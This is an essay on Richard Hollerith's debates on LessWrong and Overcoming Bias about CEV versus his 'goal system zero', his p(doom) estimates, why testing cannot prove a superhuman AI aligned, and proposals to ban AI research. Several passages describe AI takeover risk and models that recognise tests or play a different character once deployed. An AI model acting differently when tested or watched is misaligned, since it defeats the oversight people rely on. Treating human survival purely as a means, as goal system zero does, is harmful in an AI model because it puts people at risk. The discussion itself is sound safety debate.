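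This exchange comes close to the core of their disagreement. Hollerith wanted something like the simple aim and was prepared to rebuild everything else from it, while Yudkowsky wanted to keep the many separate values humans have. The chess analogy doesn't show which of them was right, because Deep Blue's designers had a single aim, whereas nobody designed humans to have one.

Hollerith made his sharpest remarks during a series of posts in which Yudkowsky asked what a good life would contain if technology could solve all the usual problems. Yudkowsky wrote that, if all went well, the question "What is fun?" would determine the shape of a billion galaxies, using "fun" broadly to include challenge and discovery. Hollerith, posting as Richard_Hollerith2, replied that he objected to most of what Yudkowsky wanted for the far future, and probably to this sentence more than any other recent one.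 He said a billion galaxies of fun would not leave much for "things that might be actually important". He admitted he was irritable about it and said he was avoiding a close reading of the series to protect his mood.

The commenter ShardPhoenix had asked whether people who could modify themselves never to get bored would still need fun, and Hollerith complained that Yudkowsky hadn't answered. He wrote that everyone alive now has to manage their inner experience to avoid becoming too bored or too sad, just as everyone has to make sure of an income. Earning money takes up most of many people's waking hours, but few would call it the purpose of the universe. Hollerith saw no reason to organize galaxies around fun if a mind could do without it, as a rich person does without wages.

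Yudkowsky's point about boredom is a partial answer, because a mind that deletes its boredom may stop looking for anything new. But Hollerith's AI would keep doing physics, whether or not it found physics interesting, as long as new physics might improve its chance of having permanent effects. The danger would come later, if it concluded that it had nothing useful left to learn.

### Friendship and survival as means

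When Ben Jones asked whether he would really modify himself in this way, Hollerith said he sincerely would. He then extended the point to friendship, love, sex, pleasure, health, wealth, security, justice and fairness, and finally to his own survival and that of his friends and loved ones. He valued all of these as means. He later recalled that, while he was loyal to goal system zero, he valued his own life only for his usefulness to it.

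In Yudkowsky's pneumonia example, Hollerith would count the sister's survival as a means, just like the penicillin. He would still treat her, since she could do far more lasting good alive and people who abandon their families are seldom much use to others. His everyday behaviour might therefore look quite normal. But he would have to let her die if that gave a slightly better chance of a permanent improvement, because he would have no other value to weigh against that chance.

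One older comment on Hollerith's account page seems to conflict with the complaint about fun. It expresses support for mammals ("down with the mammals") and no objection to turning whole galaxies into superintelligent matter "dedicated to mammalian happiness and mammalian preference". These words may not be his, because he often opened his comments by quoting the person he was answering, without marking the quotation. The remark that follows, which doubts that anyone would soon define fun for minds very unlike those of mammals, sounds much more like him. Hollerith did speak in favour of extrapolated human values years later, but one ambiguous comment is poor evidence that he already held that view.

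### One person's values under CEV

Hollerith objected to CEV mainly because of the future he expected it to produce. He thought most people on Overcoming Bias were too easily satisfied with answers about which values should apply in a drastically changed world, and he advised a newcomer to stay confused and be extremely sceptical of the popular answers. Yudkowsky seldom replied to him directly. The known replies are short, chiefly the joke about the alien and the answer about black holes, so his case against Hollerith has to be pieced together from what he wrote to others.

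In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky applied his ban on programming in personal values to himself. He was strongly individualistic and hoped a superintelligence would set up better rules for the world and then fade into the background, but he refused to program in even that hope. A builder who chose goal system zero would break that ban. Hanson thought the difference was smaller than Yudkowsky claimed. He argued that wanting an AI to follow everyone's extrapolated wishes is still one man's wish, and that many people would see the attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that sharing a pie among three people is morally better than taking it all, even if the person who shares it does so because he values fairness.

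The comparison is fair, but it leaves open the case of a person who is right when everyone else is wrong. A commenter under *Invisible Frameworks* put this as a dilemma. If all humans share every right goal that anyone has, extrapolating one person would be enough. If some right goals are not shared, an AI that follows humanity as a whole may fail to do what is right.

Another commenter answered that CEV needn't exclude a goal just because few people hold it. If one person wants a candy bar and nobody minds, the AI can supply it. If someone wants to maximize paperclips, the AI can set aside some resources for paperclips and use the rest for houses and other things people want. This is more generous than Yudkowsky's own description, in which the AI acts where wishes agree, but it suggests what Hollerith might get. Dividing a billion galaxies equally among seven billion people would give him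 a seventh of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars.

That would be enough for a great deal of physics, but it still wouldn't satisfy Hollerith, because under goal system zero the smallest increase in the chance of a permanent good outranks any amount of fun. If the other galaxies could add even a trillionth to that chance, he would want them too. Yudkowsky's values would allow giving him a share, but an AI with goal system zero could not do the same for others unless their happiness happened to be useful.

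Phil Goetz, another regular commenter, asked whether CEV could lead to a decision to abandon CEV. On Yudkowsky's account, CEV ends by writing new code to replace the AI that ran it, so it could in principle produce almost anything humanity's extrapolated wishes supported. CEV could therefore end in goal system zero if Hollerith was right and people who knew more would come to agree with him. An AI that started with goal system zero would have no comparable way to discover that Hollerith was wrong.

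## Hollerith's later views on AI risk

Hollerith came to doubt that anyone would know how to give a superintelligence values, an assumption behind the debate over which values to choose. His later comments focus on the danger of AI research rather than on which values an AI should have.

He had worried about the danger from the start. In the Overcoming Bias years, someone remarked that people who don't try to code a general AI don't succeed, but don't fail either. Hollerith, posting as Richard_Hollerith2, called this highly irresponsible, because he thought "noodling around with general-AI designs" was the most probable cause of extinction for intelligent life from Earth. He meant AI designed to improve itself, and said he wasn't qualified to judge whether other kinds might start doing so anyway. When Yudkowsky wrote that his attempts to launch a movement around superhuman intelligence had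 got no traction, Hollerith replied that it had too much. He would have preferred that people could learn about self-improving AI only through hard work or well-informed friends.

A LessWrong user called rwallace thought such caution was itself dangerous. His example was EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb. He imagined a young researcher who might have rebuilt it and learned something crucial, but who took a job in video games for fear of blowing up the world. Without better technology, rwallace argued, humanity would stay on one planet and eventually die there, and managing that technology would take smarter software. rhollerith asked whether people could manage it without software that keeps improving itself. rwallace answered that such self-improvement was imaginary, and that human-level AI was neither necessary nor possible in the near future.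 That forecast has held up poorly, and Hollerith later said that ChatGPT already met the definition of artificial general intelligence he had used for 25 years. But rwallace was right that giving up a technology has drawbacks, and Hollerith's later proposals would require giving up a great deal.

### From 40% to 92%

On a profile last updated in September 2023, rhollerith dot com put the probability that AI research will end all human life at 0.92. His estimate had been about 0.4 until April 2022, when Yudkowsky went public with his own pessimism. Until then he had been relying on Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, which he knew could afford to employ many researchers.

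Hollerith's estimate of the chance of survival thus fell from 0.6 to 0.08, so about 87% of that estimate had depended on one small organisation. Although he criticised Yudkowsky's plans and morals, he evidently trusted Yudkowsky's judgment of how hard the technical problem was. The two men's estimates therefore aren't independent, and citing Hollerith in support of Yudkowsky's pessimism largely means counting Yudkowsky's judgment twice.

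Other people who worried about AI gave much lower numbers. SSC Podcast (2023) lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10–20%, and the average person working in AI alignment at about 30%, but puts Yudkowsky above 90%. It adds that there were other pessimists, though few were both famous and on record with a number.

Seth Herd, another LessWrong participant, wrote that almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the risk disagrees with a figure above 90%, and named Christiano and Rohin Shah as examples. rhollerith objected that both were alignment researchers. People who think doom is over 90% likely will tend to expect alignment research to fail, so they seldom enter the field or stay in it. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who study the question, half might estimate 90% and leave the field, while the other half estimate 20% and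 stay. A survey of the field would then find an average of 20%, although the average for all 100 is 55%.

Herd accepted that this was a real bias and that estimates of the difficulty should rise somewhat. But he pointed out that someone who decides bridges are too dangerous to build, and so never becomes an engineer, doesn't know much about bridge safety. He proposed judging people by how long they had worked on the problem and how fairly they had considered arguments they disliked. By that standard, Yudkowsky's opinion counts for a lot, but Hollerith's adds little because he largely took it from Yudkowsky.

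Some researchers who stayed in the field now sound closer to Hollerith. Forbes Australia (November 2026), in *Sock puppets*, reported Christiano's warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The Center for AI Safety (September 2026), in *AISN #81*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. Neither statement is directly comparable to Hollerith's 0.92, because Christiano was talking about takeover, which some people might survive, and Hollerith set no deadline. Still, a steady risk of 10% per decade would take about 240 years to reach a cumulative 0.92, and Hollerith was worried about AI designs that might appear within ten years.

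Hubinger also judged current models low-risk, and Hollerith roughly agreed. On his Hacker News profile, which mentions ChatGPT 5.0 and so probably dates from mid-2025 or later, Hollerith says he doesn't expect that model or Google's Gemini 2.5 to take over the world. He fears later systems that learn constantly, as people do, and are much better at working towards long-term goals.

### Why testing isn't enough

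Hollerith also had an argument of his own about why safety is hard to establish. Karl von Wendt had asked on LessWrong whether anyone could ever be confident that an AI smarter than humans was aligned, meaning that it had goals people would want it to have. He suggested that a test of a chatbot only examines a character the underlying model is playing, and that the model could play another one later. rhollerith replied with a much simpler machine, a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another. The number of possible input pairs is:

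2^64 × 2^64 = 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

Hollerith imagined a million perfect copies of the circuit running in parallel. If each copy checked a billion pairs a second, they would need about 10^16 years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

Engineers manage anyway because they know how division works. Hollerith described the circuit as 64 sub-circuits, each producing one bit of the answer, and so similar that an engineer can understand any differences between neighbours. He didn't give a proof, but binary long division shows how one argument can cover every input. The circuit reads the dividend one bit at a time, from the left. Let a be the part it has read, b the divisor (which is not zero), q the quotient so far and r the remainder. After every step, the following should be true:

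a = b × q + r, with 0 ≤ r < b

The equation is true at the start, when a, q and r are all zero. Reading the next bit, d, changes a to 2a + d and leaves 2r + d to divide by b. Since r is at most b − 1, 2r + d is at most 2b − 1, so b goes into it at most once. If b fits, the circuit writes a 1 and subtracts b. Otherwise it writes a 0. In both cases the equation is true again. After 64 steps it is true of the whole dividend, for any dividend and divisor.

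Even experts make mistakes in such designs. Hollerith recalled the 1994 flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip, which cost the company about $475 million. Intel then turned to formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification.

The analogy is a good warning against relying on tests but offers little guidance on what to do instead. A division circuit has a one-line specification, and nobody has written one for "good for humanity". Engineers also design the circuit's parts for known purposes, whereas training sets the billions of numbers in a neural network without anyone choosing what each should do.

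Testing a sample of inputs can show that errors are rare, but only if the sample is typical of later use. If a thousand randomly chosen divisions all come out right, the error rate is probably below 0.3%. Tests of an AI might not be typical, because it might recognise a test or later acquire powers that it lacked at the time. Hollerith added that most of the tests people would want to run on an AI much more powerful than themselves probably can't be run safely.

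Hollerith's best point was that designers have to start over when a test fails, and humans can't do that billions of times. If only one design in 2^30 were acceptable, finding it by guessing and testing would take about a billion attempts. That is 30 bits of selection, and he thought a successful project would need tens or hundreds of bits, so most of the selection would have to come from understanding the design. Von Wendt agreed that testing was not enough. Another commenter thought better methods, such as studying a network's internal workings, could still make alignment possible. Hollerith didn't rule that out, and elsewhere noted that alignment researchers have other tools besides tests.

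### Whether alignment research helps

Hollerith doubted that anyone would gain this understanding in time. Citing Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, he said that alignment was essentially hopeless without a pause of many decades. He writes in his Hacker News profile that the search for a good plan will probably take at least three or four decades. In a 2025 exchange he gave alignment a 70% chance of success if work on AI capabilities stopped for 150 years and people used the time to become smarter and wiser. He suggested "postpone the intelligence explosion for a few centuries" as a better motto than "pause AI".

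He also thought alignment research had so far made the situation slightly worse, because researchers had published ideas that help people build more powerful AI while making almost no progress on controlling it. He therefore held that "the fewer people trained in technical alignment, the better", although he allowed that individual careers might help. He gave no example of a harmful idea in these remarks. A plausible one is training models on human feedback, which Christiano helped pioneer and which made chatbots much more useful to the companies selling them.

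Knight Lee disputed this in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, during an argument about whether to support Anthropic. He put annual spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and spending on capabilities at $200 billion, so a company that added similar amounts to both should speed up safety far more. He then asked Hollerith to compare two probabilities:

P1 = the chance that extra alignment work saves humanity when it would otherwise have died

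P2 = the chance that extra alignment work dooms humanity when it would otherwise have survived

The extra work raises the chance of survival by P1 − P2. Knight Lee thought P1 was obviously larger than P2. He said that if a small advance in capabilities were enough to kill everyone, humanity was probably doomed anyway. He found it very hard to believe that people would survive $200 billion of capabilities research with $0.1 billion of alignment research, but die if the figures were $210 billion and $1 billion.

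Hollerith agreed that humanity was probably doomed anyway but denied that P1 was larger. Most of his remaining hope lay in something other than alignment, such as a government powerful enough to ban AI research, and anything that made AI arrive sooner left less time for that to happen. As an invented example, if the chance of an effective ban is 1% a year and extra alignment research brings superintelligence forward by a month, losing that month lowers the chance of survival by about 0.08 percentage points. The research is worth doing only if it raises the chance of solving alignment by more than that.

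So Hollerith only has to show that a dollar of alignment research has close to zero benefit, not that it is as dangerous as a dollar spent on capabilities. To argue this, he compared the two fields' records. Capabilities researchers had produced breakthroughs that nearly everyone in their field recognised, including Geoffrey Hinton's work on deep networks in 2006, the image classifier AlexNet in 2012, and the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind modern language models. He saw nothing comparable in alignment after more than two decades. He suspected that each insight there depended on an earlier one that nobody had yet found, in which case more money would not help much.

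Knight Lee replied that long failure shows a problem is hard but doesn't show that more work is useless. He added that capabilities research had also gone on for decades without getting very far, and that preventing disaster might require solving a single very hard problem, whose solution could come suddenly. This reply seems right, though limited. The lack of breakthroughs that Hollerith cited supports a low P1, but he had no comparable evidence for how much time had been lost because of alignment research.

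### Secrecy and bans

Hollerith wanted to slow AI down. When a commenter objected that a pause would move AI research underground and make safety work much harder, Hollerith, posting as rhollerith, said he would be "overjoyed" if the research went underground. He thought the danger came mainly from thousands of researchers who were free to work together and read each other's results, and that small hidden groups that couldn't publish would progress far more slowly.

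The objector, however, was thinking of secret military research. He expected it to take the lead within about three years if private companies paused, and thought no later pause would then be possible because it would need a treaty against secret weapons research. A military programme with thousands of staff and its own computers would not be much like a hidden cell. Another participant, mako yass, added that US leaders seemed to believe their country's advantage lay in working openly. Hollerith conceded that research was very unlikely to go underground, and said he had been discussing whether that would be desirable, not whether it was feasible.

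Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in *Why a research ban that seems extreme*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private, and that some might share results in secret, but argue that making the research illegal would still slow it down a lot. Hollerith argues on his Hacker News profile that, because some researchers will persist for ideological reasons after a ban, it should come while they still have too far to go to finish the work in hiding. He would lift the ban once most AI experts agreed that someone had a solid plan for control.

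Most of the ways he imagined a ban coming about were grim. He guessed there was a good chance that either Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping would shut down AI research if he ruled the world, because its effects on society are so unpredictable. The most plausible scenario he could quickly think of was a war between the United States and China. If the United States won, it might control the factories that make the most advanced chips and press Beijing to stop the teaching and publishing of deep learning. He thought that power over the countries with such factories would probably be enough to impose a ban. To discourage others from building their own factories, the ruling group could sell chips worldwide that were locked against running AI, much as an iPhone blocks unapproved software.

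Hollerith knew that some readers would find world domination worse than extinction, and said he needed an example of something that could actually happen. Knight Lee answered that a war was unnecessary, since enough large countries could agree to close the chip supply chain if they were frightened enough. But he doubted this would last 150 years, because countries outside the agreement would eventually build their own factories. He liked the locked chips, and suggested using them for export controls now.

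MIRI's own proposal is closer to Knight Lee's. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call for states to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. Hollerith also saw hope in ordinary politics, pointing out that the US and British governments could close or nationalise the leading labs and that most of their voters dislike AI. An agreement or a law has an advantage over his other scenarios, since a war between two nuclear powers could kill much of the humanity it was meant to save.

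### The remark on extrapolated values

In the same years, Hollerith commented favorably on CEV, whose likely results he had once opposed. The discussion seems to have been about how much work would remain for humans if they obtained an AI design from another civilization that had already solved alignment. Hollerith said that depended on how the civilization had solved it. If its AI served the coherently extrapolated values of the living members of "the species that created the AI", humans could copy the design blindly, with a very high probability of "a very good outcome here on Earth".

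Because such a design contains no list of values, a copy that humans built would look up human wishes rather than those of the original designers. Hollerith noted that the copy would have to learn human wishes correctly before acting on anyone's behalf.

In a separate comment, rhollerith disagreed with someone he remembered as calling CEV unworkable. He said that humans could probably achieve it with enough time, money, talent and protection from meddling. He could have believed this and still thought the result would waste a billion galaxies.

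The remark about a good outcome goes further, but "here on Earth" limits it. Hollerith was answering a question about what would happen to people, and even a supporter of goal system zero could say that an AI acting on human wishes would be good for humans. His fear of extinction is equally ambiguous, because an AI that killed everyone to make paperclips would be a disaster under either set of values.

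The better evidence of a change is that he used the past tense when he recalled his loyalty to goal system zero. He had evidently stopped regarding it as his own by then, though he didn't say there what had replaced it. In the later comments he writes of "our survival" as something to hope for, and never adds that it matters only for its permanent effects.
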